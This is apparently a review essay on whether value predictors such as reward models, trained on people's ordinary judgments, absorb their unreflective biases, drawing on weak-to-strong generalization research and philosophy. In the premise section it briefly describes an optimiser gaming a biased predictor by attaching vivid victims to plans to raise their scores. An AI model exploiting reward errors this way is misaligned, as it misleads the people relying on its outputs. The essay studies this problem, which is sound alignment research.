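# Would a Value Predictor Learn People's Unreflective Biases? The Analogy with Strong Models Copying Weak Supervisors' Errors

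## The argument that a value predictor would learn bias

A *value predictor* is a model trained to predict what people value, prefer or judge right. The most familiar kind is the reward model used to train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same request, the reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The people comparing answers usually have only the time and information the task gives them. They may favour an answer because it flatters them, or a policy because they can picture one of its beneficiaries, and they would take back some of these choices if they thought for longer. A model trained on the choices might learn what people would stand by after thinking, but it might also learn habits they would disown.

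Researchers have studied a similar problem by training a strong AI model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model usually becomes more accurate than the weak one, but it copies some of the weak model's mistakes. If people's everyday judgments differ from their considered ones in roughly the way the weak model's labels differ from the truth, a value predictor should copy people's biases too.

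### Why predict considered values at all

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell described the general plan in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019): ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and optimise an AI system to do well by that model. They did not expect people to answer such questions accurately, so the machine learning was not the only uncertainty. People have limited knowledge and reasoning ability, they have cognitive and ethical biases, and how a question is asked affects how much those biases distort the answer. When OpenAI announced the paper, it presented the plan as its own hope and conceded that some of people's ethical beliefs are "inconsistent on reflection".

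Discussing that concession requires four terms. An *ordinary judgment* is one a person gives in the usual way, without special time, information or argument. A *reflected judgment* is one the person actually gives after a specified process of reflection, such as an hour with the best arguments on each side. *Reflective endorsement* is what the person would approve of after reflecting well, whether or not they ever do so. Experimenters can collect reflected judgments but not reflective endorsement itself. A reflected judgment is only evidence of reflective endorsement, since an hour of reflection can go badly. An *unreflective bias* is a systematic pattern in ordinary judgments that the same people would reject on reflection; a philosopher's disapproval does not make a pattern a bias in this sense.

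The best-known proposal to aim AI at reflective endorsement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and understood themselves better. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is none. You bring lemonade because you expect your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Similarly, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Yudkowsky extrapolates because people's present wishes would make poor permanent instructions for an AI. Ancient Greeks, for example, might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

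Nobody can run this extrapolation on real people, so something has to estimate its result. In the proposal described on LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI "would predict what an idealized version of us would want". Yudkowsky thinks the full scheme is far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI, but less ambitious versions also need such a prediction. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2023), by Eric Landgrebe, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn, included one such version in a survey of 1,000 people in the United States. Respondents rated five ways of instructing a very capable AI system, one of which was to do what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think about it. They generally rated reflective instructions higher than unreflective ones, and rated "whatever the company wants" very low. These ratings are themselves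 ordinary judgments about the worth of reflection, so they are limited evidence, but they do suggest that the idea makes sense to people outside the field.

The worry about present preferences persists in recent work. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, but not as the final standard, because the preferences people express can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and would stop aiming at aggregated preferences altogether. They observe that people say they want accurate and honest AI, but reward the answer that feels right when they rate actual answers. They propose a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which developers can check against something other than approval. That would help where an outside check exists, as it does for vaccination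 rates. But Kazeev and Phan leave a wide range of legitimate trade-offs above the floor to people's own values, including the choice between helping one person and helping several others, so someone still has to predict what people would want in those cases.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The laboratory experiments come from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study a problem they expected to face later, when people would supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained it on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. This less capable source of labels is called the *weak supervisor*. Next they trained a much more capable model, the *strong student*, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. Finally, they trained the same strong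 model on correct answers to see how well it could do without the weak supervisor's mistakes. The *ground truth* is the set of labels the experimenters treat as correct when they score a student.

Their main measure is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the fully trained strong model that the student closes:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

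The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model trained on ground truth. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Burns and colleagues also measured *student-supervisor agreement*, the share of test cases on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes, because the supervisor doesn't have enough correct answers to account for all the agreement. The mistakes that matter most are *systematic errors*, which follow a pattern and so can be predicted from the input.

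In the analogy, the weak supervisor is a person giving ordinary judgments, the strong student is the value predictor, and the ground truth is the person's judgments after reflection. "Weak" here means lacking time, facts or arguments, rather than lacking intelligence.

Burns and colleagues do not extend their experiments in this way themselves. Their plan for using such methods assumes that the hard philosophical questions about human values can wait until after they have aligned a first AI researcher. One of their tasks shows how large the extension is. The students learn to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and the ground truth is ordinary human comparisons. A student with a perfect score on that task would have recovered people's ordinary judgments, including their biases.

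### A hundred cases

Suppose people judge 100 cases, each a choice between two ways of spending the same money. In some cases, one option helps a single child identified by name and photograph, while the other helps a larger group of people described only by a number. Suppose we also have the judgment that the same people reach on each case after a good process of reflection.

Ordinary judgments match the reflected ones in 80 of the 100 cases. Of the 20 mistakes, 15 follow a pattern in which people chose the vivid victim but would choose the other option on reflection. The remaining 5 are random. They happened because someone misread a line or was tired, and nothing in the case itself would let an observer predict them.

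A capable model trained on many ordinary judgments of this sort can learn the preference for vivid victims, since that preference is visible in the inputs. The slips are random, so the model cannot learn them, and in those 5 cases it gives the usual answer, which is right. When tested on these 100 cases, the model therefore agrees with the ordinary labels in 95 and with the reflected judgments in 85. With 100 as the ceiling, its PGR is (85 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80), or 0.25.

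| | Agreement with ordinary judgments | Agreement with reflected judgments | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary judgments themselves | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Predictor that learns the whole pattern | 95 | 85 | 0.25 |
| Predictor that corrects 5 of the 15 patterned mistakes | 90 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Predictor of reflected judgments | 80 | 100 | 1 |

The biased predictor improves on the people who trained it only by averaging out the noise in their labels, and it does not correct their bias. More labels of the same kind would make the averaging more reliable but would not change the result in the 15 cases.

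Developers usually have only ordinary judgments to test against. The standard procedure is to hold some of these labels back, measure how well each candidate model predicts them, and keep the best model. In the table, this procedure keeps the predictor that scores 95 and discards the one that scores 80, although the discarded model is right every time. A predictor that makes none of the random mistakes and *k* of the patterned ones scores 80 + *k* on ordinary judgments and 100 − *k* on reflected ones, so each patterned mistake it avoids lowers its score by one point on the only test the developer can run.

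*The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers whether one could work out what a person wants given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered the problem wide open even under these assumptions. The usual rule that a more accurate model is better leads to "human mimicry and no farther", because accuracy doesn't show which parts of human behaviour are mistakes. The table would also contain the person's reflected judgments, since some entries record what they would say after hearing all the arguments. But someone would have to decide which entries count as good reflection, and predictive accuracy cannot settle that.

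### The argument, premise by premise

1. A strong student copies its supervisor's errors when those errors are systematic and easy to predict.
2. Ordinary judgments depart systematically from reflected judgments.
3. Capable models can predict those departures well, and training on ordinary judgments rewards them for doing so.
4. Therefore a value predictor trained on ordinary judgments learns the bias.

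Yudkowsky made most of this argument in a few lines of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Human raters, he wrote, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors. He added a reason to think the damage would grow with use. The rate of fifteen mistakes in a hundred applies to a fixed set of cases, but a system that optimises against the predictor chooses its own cases, and it will find that attaching a vivid victim to a plan raises the plan's score. The share of bad verdicts among the plans it settles on could be much higher than 15 per cent.

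The premises need different kinds of support. Premise 1 draws on the laboratory analogy, and Burns and colleagues found that the extent to which it holds depends heavily on the kind of error. Premise 2 is about people, and its truth doesn't depend on language models. It also needs an account of which changes of mind count as corrections, and philosophers disagree about that. If people's second thoughts differed from their first only at random, a model would have no pattern to learn, and the argument would fail.

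Premise 3 could support much of the conclusion even without the experiments. A model lowers its training loss by learning anything predictable in the labels, and a preference for vivid victims is predictable. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may understate how readily a student copies its supervisor's errors. Their strong models had never specifically learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they train on human text as current models do. They borrow the term "human simulator" for a model that reports what a person would say when it could have given its own best answer. On this point, replacing small models with human supervisors makes the conclusion more likely than the experiments alone would suggest.

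### The hope on the other side

The same experiments also give grounds for optimism, which one can state as a further premise:

5. The model already represents the reflected verdict, and training need only bring it out.

Burns and colleagues made this argument about capabilities in general. A model that can write complicated code can presumably also detect whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak supervisor need not teach it that. The labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing capabilities is wanted. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of moral argument, regret and second thoughts may be able to predict fairly well what people conclude when they think carefully about vivid victims. Ordinary judgments are right in 80 cases out of 100, which might be enough to point the model towards those considered conclusions.

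Premise 5 is compatible with premises 2 and 3. A model can represent both what people say and what they would say on reflection, so what matters is which of the two training brings out. Training can be treated, very roughly, as weighing the hypothesis that the labels are reflected verdicts with 20 per cent noise against the hypothesis that they are ordinary verdicts with 5 per cent noise. In the example, each labelled case favours the ordinary reading by a factor of about 1.35 on average. Ten cases typically make that about 20 to 1, and a hundred make it more than ten trillion to one. Fine-tuning a neural network is not ideal reasoning, and one concept may be much easier for a model to learn than another. Still, the calculation shows that for the model to predict reflected verdicts, either training has to be light enough to preserve its initial leaning towards them, or something besides the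 labels has to hold it there.

Burns and colleagues list a version of premise 5 among the assumptions of their own plan. They assume that the model has a suitable concept, such as honesty, and extends it to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. They add that such assumptions shouldn't be treated as valid by default. Their most effective method on language tasks, the *confidence loss*, relies on something similar. It adds a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the label differs. In the 15 patterned cases, this can help only if the model's own prediction is the reflected verdict. If the model already favours the vivid victim, the extra term will make it more confident in the mistake.

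## Which supervisor mistakes strong models copy

According to premise 1, a strong student copies its supervisor's errors when those errors are systematic and easy to predict. Burns and colleagues provided the original evidence for this and the main reason to qualify it. Their students were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, not yet trained to be chatbots. The models shared an architecture and pretraining data, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

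For the language tasks, the experimenters turned 22 public datasets, on subjects from science to ethics, into yes-or-no questions. Each dataset had about equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent. They trained the supervisor on one half of each dataset and had it label the other half for the student. In the chess task, the models had to find the best next move in a puzzle. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000. For reward modelling, they used the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

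### Plain training on weak labels

The baseline in each case was naive fine-tuning, which means training the student on the weak labels with nothing added to discourage copying.

| Task | PGR after naive fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
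| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every pairing, even though training rewarded them only for matching the supervisor. The poorest result came on the task most like value prediction, and Burns and colleagues list its contrast with the language tasks among their open questions. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Bad labels can therefore make a model lose skill it already had, so even if a value predictor starts out knowing what people would think on reflection, training could erode that knowledge.

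The experimenters also tested whether the students did well only because they had already seen the answers in human text. They had AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent, label pictures for a newer model pretrained without labels. The student reached 64.2 per cent, against 74.9 for the same model trained on correct labels, which closed about two fifths of the gap between AlexNet and the correctly trained model.

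### How much of the error students copied

On yes-or-no questions, one can count the copied mistakes from three numbers. Agreement covers the cases where student and supervisor are both right and those where both are wrong. The student's accuracy covers the cases where both are right and those where the student corrects the supervisor. Since every supervisor mistake is either copied or corrected, it follows that

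share of cases where both are wrong = (agreement − student accuracy + supervisor error rate) ÷ 2

For the hundred cases of vivid victims and larger groups, this gives (0.95 − 0.85 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.15, or the 15 patterned mistakes. By the same formula, a student has copied more than half of its supervisor's mistakes exactly when it agrees with the supervisor more often than it is right.

With naive fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was high on all three kinds of task and at every model size, and often well above the supervisors' accuracy. So the students were copying some errors even while they improved on their supervisors overall.

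Students copied their supervisors more as training went on. A student that fit unlimited weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw students move towards that result even with limited data. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling ground truth often rose at first and then fell, well before it had trained on every example once. Ordinary overfitting comes from memorising particular examples, but the student had not yet trained on any example twice, so it must have been learning general patterns in the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes.

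On the language tasks, stopping training when the student's true accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than choosing the stopping point by fit to held-out weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. But finding the true peak requires the true answers. Developers who have only ordinary judgments would have to choose the stopping point by fit to those judgments, and the 10-point difference gives a rough idea of how much improvement they would miss.

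At first sight, one finding goes against premise 1. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit any labels, including wrong ones. Agreement with the supervisor fell as students got larger, and it fell most where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

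That is plausible, since little in a model's pretraining would help it predict where a small model will misread a long sentence. If premise 3 holds, the model can predict people's errors well, so the trend might even reverse with human supervisors.

### Mistakes made to order

The experimenters also created artificial supervisor mistakes to test whether strong models copy some kinds more than others. These experiments are more relevant to value prediction than the main results, because a bias such as favouring vivid victims is unlike the mistakes a small language model makes.

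The first experiment tested a case where the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. The supervisors and students were simple classifiers trained on a mid-sized model's internal representations of questions from SciQ, a set of science questions. Each representation is a long list of numbers. A supervisor could read only the first part of each list, while the student read all of it, so the student could match the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The students improved very little on their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

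Next they replaced these labels with the correct answers and flipped enough of them at random to keep the overall accuracy the same. The student became much more accurate than its labels because the random mistakes averaged out. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that read 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as the biased predictor did in the hundred cases when it corrected 5 mistakes and repeated 15.

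In a second set of experiments, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned full language models on several datasets. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model. What varied was which labels they flipped:

- random questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which a strong model trained on correct answers was least confident
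- the questions that this strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

All these label sets were equally accurate, but the students' PGR varied enormously between them. During training, students given a real weak model's labels often improved for a while and then began to copy its errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students copied them much faster. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving until the end of training.

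Of these errors, the long-question ones are the most like a simple human bias. The labels are wrong when the question is visibly long, so a student can fit them by reversing its own answer on long questions. A preference for vivid victims also depends on an easily visible feature of the case. If models copy errors faster when the trigger is easier to detect, they should learn many human biases quickly.

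In the most extreme experiment, the experimenters added a sentence to every question, including the test questions, that stated the weak supervisor's verdict and asked what the model thought. The strong model could then match the supervisor's labels without knowing anything about the subject. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks, and the confidence loss also did poorly in most cases. The questions a value predictor receives won't state the ordinary verdict, so it would have to work that verdict out from the case. How close its PGR comes to 0 depends on how well it can do that.

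These results support premise 1. They also mean that if we knew ordinary judgments were right 80 per cent of the time, we could infer little about the predictor trained on them, because two label sets with the same accuracy can produce very different students.

### Inherited and filtered error

A theorem explains part of this pattern. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered models that predict a number, such as a rating, with error measured as the average squared difference. The student picks, from all the functions it can express, the one closest to the supervisor's labels. Usually some difference between student and labels remains, and they call its average square the *misfit*. They proved that

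student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor, with both measured as squared error. The proof treats each function as a point and squared error as squared distance. The student is the point closest to the supervisor among the functions it can express, and the truth is also one of those functions. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

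The theorem assumes that the truth is among the functions the student can express, and that the set of those functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when fine-tuning changes only a network's last linear layer. The theorem also assumes that the student finds the closest function exactly, though a second theorem allows small departures from this, with extra error terms.

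Suppose people rate options on a numerical scale. Their ordinary ratings are 2 points higher than their reflected ratings when an option helps a vivid victim and 2 points lower when it doesn't, and both kinds of option are equally common. Each ordinary rating is also off by another point, up or down, for reasons unconnected with the option. The average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. Suppose the student can take the reflected rating, add any amount *a* when the option helps a vivid victim, and subtract *a* when it doesn't. Its average squared distance from the labels is (2 − *a*)² + 1, which is smallest at *a* = 2, so it learns the whole vividness bias. Its misfit is then 1 and its error is 4. The student has *inherited* the vividness bias, which it can represent, and *filtered out* the other error, which it can't.

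A student that couldn't represent vividness would be stuck at *a* = 0. Its ratings would be perfect, though they would fit the labels badly, with a misfit of 5. In this theory, being unable to express a bias protects a student from it. Value predictors would lack this protection against the vividness bias, because a model trained on human text can certainly distinguish vivid victims from others.

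Charikar and colleagues tested the result on simulated data, chemical properties of molecules, essay marks and French reviews of public services, and the gain tracked the misfit closely. All these tasks involve predicting a number. Charikar and colleagues note that when a model chooses between categories, the kind of disagreement can matter as well as the amount. The experiments with manufactured errors had also shown this. For a value predictor that picks one of two options, the theorem helps explain the mechanism but doesn't guarantee a gain.

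What happens when the student can't express the truth either? Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for students that fit labels by least squares on a fixed representation:

student's error = floor + inherited error

The floor is the error the student would have even with correct labels, so the student beats its supervisor only if it filters out more error than its own limits add. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. The student's error is lower when it can't represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. The ratings example gives the same figures with a floor of 2. If the student can represent the vividness error but not the slips, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisors' 5. If it can represent only the slips, its error is 2 + 1 = 3.

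A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Their experiments are all synthetic and don't show how often the more accurate supervisor is the worse teacher in practice.

### Whether the student needs an advantage

A student's ability to represent its supervisor's errors doesn't fully explain which ones it copies. A large network could probably represent almost any bias in its labels, so if representation were all that mattered, it should filter out almost nothing. Yet the largest students improved most on the language tasks. Later theorists have tried to explain this by how the student trains, how many labels it trains on and what it had already learned.

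Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can come out ahead:

- **The supervisor fitted its own training data too closely.** It picked up noise, and a student with a stronger penalty on large weights smooths some of it away. If the supervisor's own penalty was already strong enough, this student cannot improve on it.
- **The student's penalty suits the task better.** Such a student can beat even a supervisor whose penalty was as well tuned as possible.
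- **The student already knows the hard part.** The task combines an easy component with a hard one that is common to many tasks. The student learns the easy component from the supervisor and keeps the hard one from its pretraining.

The last of these is close to the hope in premise 5. However, the proof covers networks whose first layer takes a single training step. That is very little training, and the students described earlier often got worse with more training.

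In all three cases the student has some advantage that its supervisor lacked, but a student can improve on its supervisor without one. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, in linear models, a student can improve on a supervisor of identical capacity by damping the noise left by the supervisor's training. The student comes closer to what the supervisor would have learned with ideal training. In human judgment, the counterpart to that ideally trained supervisor would be a person who never slips or tires but still prefers the vivid victim.

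In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a supervisor and a student that can express the same linear functions, follow the same training rule and train until they fit their data perfectly. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it trains on the right number of the supervisor's labels. When there are fewer labels than adjustable weights, many settings of the weights fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest weights. This solution keeps only part of what the supervisor learned, and that part may contain more signal and less noise. The student gets too little signal if it has too few labels, and it inherits the noise if it has too many. Under some conditions, two separate ranges of label numbers work, but the range between them doesn't.

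When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than its supervisor, they found that extra labels helped under some conditions, but under others too many labels still eliminated the gain. They also point to a large study of distillation, in which one language model learns from another's outputs. The gain there also vanished once the student had seen enough examples, even with a large gap in capacity between the two models. Collecting more ordinary judgments to improve a value predictor may, past some point, mainly make it better at copying people's mistakes.

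In these linear models, the error that students filter out comes from the supervisor's limited or noisy training data, and it would disappear with unlimited data. A human bias may persist however much experience a person has. For example, someone who has read a thousand charity appeals may favour vividly described victims as much as they did at first.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of systematic errors in a weak supervisor's labels. When a student is at distance *d* from the truth, training pulls it towards the truth with an average strength of at least μ*d*² − φ*d*. The value of μ depends on the geometry of the task, and φ is an upper bound on how far the weak labels systematically push training in the wrong direction. Random errors average out, so they do not add to φ. The guaranteed pull is positive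 only while *d* is greater than φ/μ, so a student that starts further away improves at first and then stalls at a distance set by the supervisor's bias. Doubling the bias doubles that distance, and more labels of the same kind do not reduce it.

The result applies only to a student that starts reasonably close to the truth, and in the theory pretraining puts it there. Yao and colleagues tested the role of pretraining using hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Only students made from later snapshots outperformed their supervisors, and the change came fairly abruptly. Good pretraining thus seems necessary for a student to outperform its supervisor, but in the theory it does not remove the limit that the supervisor's bias imposes.

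### Misleading cues

Some systematic errors come from relying on a cue that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Cows often stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier may learn to look at the background and then mislabel a cow on sand. Machine learning researchers call this a spurious correlation. Some human biases may work the same way. A vivid story often signals serious need, and people may still respond to vividness when the need isn't serious.

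Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied when a student overcomes this kind of error. They varied the share of atypical cases, such as cows on sand, in the supervisor's training data and in the data it then labelled for the student. In their mathematical model, the student always improves on its supervisor when the two shares are equal and there are enough labels, but it may not when the shares differ.

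To see why, suppose half the test cases are untypical and the student represents typical and untypical cases quite differently from its supervisor. The supervisor's error from the misleading cue is proportional to the squared gap between 50 per cent and the untypical share in its training data. The student's error is proportional to the squared gap between that share and the untypical share in the student's training data. If both shares are 40 per cent, the supervisor's term is 0.1² = 0.01 and the student's is 0, because the supervisor's errors on the two groups average out for the student. If the student's share is instead 10 per cent, the errors no longer average out. Its term is 0.3² = 0.09, nine times the supervisor's, so the student has learned an exaggerated version of the error.

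The experiments testing this used several pretrained vision models and four image datasets, including one where the background misleads about the type of bird and another that links age with gender. Some supervisors learned from heavily skewed data, with at most 5 per cent untypical pictures. Students trained on equally skewed pictures outperformed these supervisors. As the students' pictures became more balanced, and so included more of the kind that the supervisor gets wrong, the improvement shrank.

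A developer worried that a value predictor will favor vivid victims might add many more dilemmas in which the more vivid victim is not the one in greater need. If people judge these dilemmas as they ordinarily do, the additions could strengthen the bias. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding when to rely on a weak supervisor, describes a related danger, citing evidence that label errors do far more damage when the cases change, and that confidently wrong labels can then disrupt the student model's learning altogether.

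The encouraging half of the result is harder to apply to a value predictor. In Liu and colleagues' model, the supervisor's error again shrinks to zero as its own correct training data grows. The student also gains less the more its representation of the misleading cue resembles its supervisor's. A language model learns its concepts largely from human writing, so its concept of a touching story may be quite close to ours.

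### Moral labels as ground truth

Four of the 22 language tasks were about ethics, so they look like a direct test of value prediction. They came from the ETHICS dataset, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced to measure how well language models predict widespread moral judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the dataset as having more than 130,000 scenarios in five areas. The weak-to-strong experiments used the tasks on justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. In the deontology task, the model reads a request followed by an excuse and decides whether the excuse is valid.

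As with reward modelling, however, the ground truth is ordinary human judgment, so any bias that the labellers share counts as correct.

Suppose a weak supervisor matches the human labels on 70 of 100 excuses, and the labellers would change their minds about 10 of the 100 on reflection. A student that reproduces every label, including those 10, has a PGR of 1. A student that always gives the verdict the labellers would reach on reflection matches only 90 labels, so its PGR is (90 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70), or about 0.67. PGR therefore ranks the biased student higher. A high PGR on these tasks would show that a strong model can recover ordinary moral judgments from a poor imitation of them, which is closer to evidence for premise 3 than to evidence against the argument. Readers can't check how high the PGR was on these tasks, because Burns and colleagues numbered the datasets in their plots instead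 of naming them.

Adding more labellers would not expose a bias that all of them share. Li and Cai show that if the truth were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, the labels would be identical. Comparing supervisors can therefore show how their errors differ, but not what error they have in common. Li and Cai also construct two situations with identical observations. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Without some correct labels, no method of telling whether the student has improved on its supervisor can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. For a value predictor, those correct labels would have to be judgments that people made after reflection.

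## What makes a judgment an unreflective bias

According to premise 2, ordinary judgments depart systematically from reflected ones. People do change their minds when they think, but the change doesn't always correct a bias. Suppose a donor gives to the child in the photograph instead of the larger group, and a month later she says she would choose the group. At least four things could explain the change.

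| Reason for the change | What happened to the donor | Would a value predictor learn the earlier pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | She misread the size of the group | No, because such slips average out |
| Missing information | She did not know that the group's illness was treatable | Yes, if most people lack the same fact |
| A distorting influence | The photograph swayed her, and she thinks it should not have | Yes, if the model can see that the case includes a photograph |
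| A change of values | She has come to care more about strangers than she did | Yes, but the earlier choice was no mistake by her standards at the time |

Only the distorting influence clearly makes her first judgment an unreflective bias. If she lacked information, she has no reason to reject how she weighed the options, because she would have chosen the group at once if she had known about the treatment. A value predictor could still learn the resulting mistake, but developers could prevent this by telling people the missing fact before they judge. A change of values is harder to classify. Her first gift expressed what she cared about then, so a model that predicted it was right about her values at the time. She may think her new values are better, but people can also grow more callous with time, and values don't gain authority over earlier ones just by coming later.

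Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, four economists who want to build algorithms that help people decide, offer a compact notation for this in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025). *D*(*X*) is the choice a person makes in situation *X*. *D\**(*X*) is the choice they would make if they had all the information they could feasibly get at the time, understood the context and thought carefully. The error is the difference:

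ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D\**(*X*)

If the choices are numbers, such as the size of a donation, a model that minimises squared error on a great many ordinary choices will approach *D\**(*X*) plus people's average error in situations like *X*. It therefore learns any error that doesn't average out, whether the error comes from a photograph or from a fact nobody looked up. Ludwig and colleagues don't count a decision as mistaken just because later experience changed what the person wanted.

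They also use the notation to compare what different fields assume about the error. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices treat it as close to zero. Designers of "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, assume that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Designers of recommender systems assume that errors average out. Premise 2 requires only that the error be predictable from the case, so the error can push people towards an option in some cases and away from it in others.

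Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will, summarised in a lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, uses a drug addict to explain what it means to disown an influence. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt calls this last want a *second-order volition*, a desire about which of one's desires to act on. Such an addict can say that "a force other than his own" makes him take the drug, a phrase quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The donor who resents the photograph's influence on her is in a milder version of the same position. Frankfurt also describes an addict who has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Some donors may be like that about photographs, and they have no bias to correct unless reflection gives them a view.

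### Family, omissions, disgust and numbers

Asking whether people would disown an influence divides some familiar patterns in unexpected places.

The same influence can be a value in one role and a bias in another. A father might spend money on his daughter's piano lessons that could have treated several strangers' children. If someone tells him he did it because she is his daughter, he will say that of course he did. A utilitarian may think his values are wrong, but his partiality is not an unreflective bias unless the father would come to agree. If the same man sat on a hiring committee and ranked his nephew first without realising why, he would probably be ashamed to find out. A value predictor that removed all partiality to family would therefore misrepresent his values as a father.

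Many people think it is worse to snatch a life preserver from a drowning person than to fail to offer their own. Philosophers have argued for and against this distinction between acts and omissions, and a thoughtful person could accept or reject it. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that judgments about such cases can also depend on which case people read first (*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 2015). Hardly anyone would defend letting the order matter. The same judgments can therefore reflect both a principle that people endorse and a bias that they would reject.

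Disgust divides in a similar way. Someone may feel disgust at an act, think it over, and conclude that they were responding to something degrading in the act itself. They couldn't defend their judgment this way if the disgust, or a feeling of cleanliness, came from an unrelated source. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an experiment in which a clean Lysol smell influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, though in a different direction. Nobody would offer the smell of a room as a reason for a moral judgment. But a value predictor probably wouldn't learn this bias, because descriptions of moral cases don't record what the room smelled of. An influence that leaves no trace in the input acts as noise in the training data, unless it affects all the labellers, as it might if they worked in the same room.

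Neglect of numbers seems the easiest pattern to condemn. Someone who would give $50 to save 200 people, and on another day $50 to save 2,000, may be embarrassed to see the two answers together. But they may also reply that $50 is what they can afford, not a measure of how much they value each life. Comparing answers side by side doesn't always make an apparent anomaly disappear. People usually discount small delayed sums more steeply than large ones. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes an experiment in which people considered $10 and $1,000 together, and the difference in discounting was no smaller than usual. Either these people didn't accept that the size of the sum should be irrelevant, or they didn't notice that it might be.

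### Letting people revisit their choices

Economists have done some of the most careful experiments on how people classify their own choices. They mostly use gambles, for which decision theory provides explicit principles, or axioms, that people can compare with their choices. One axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C.

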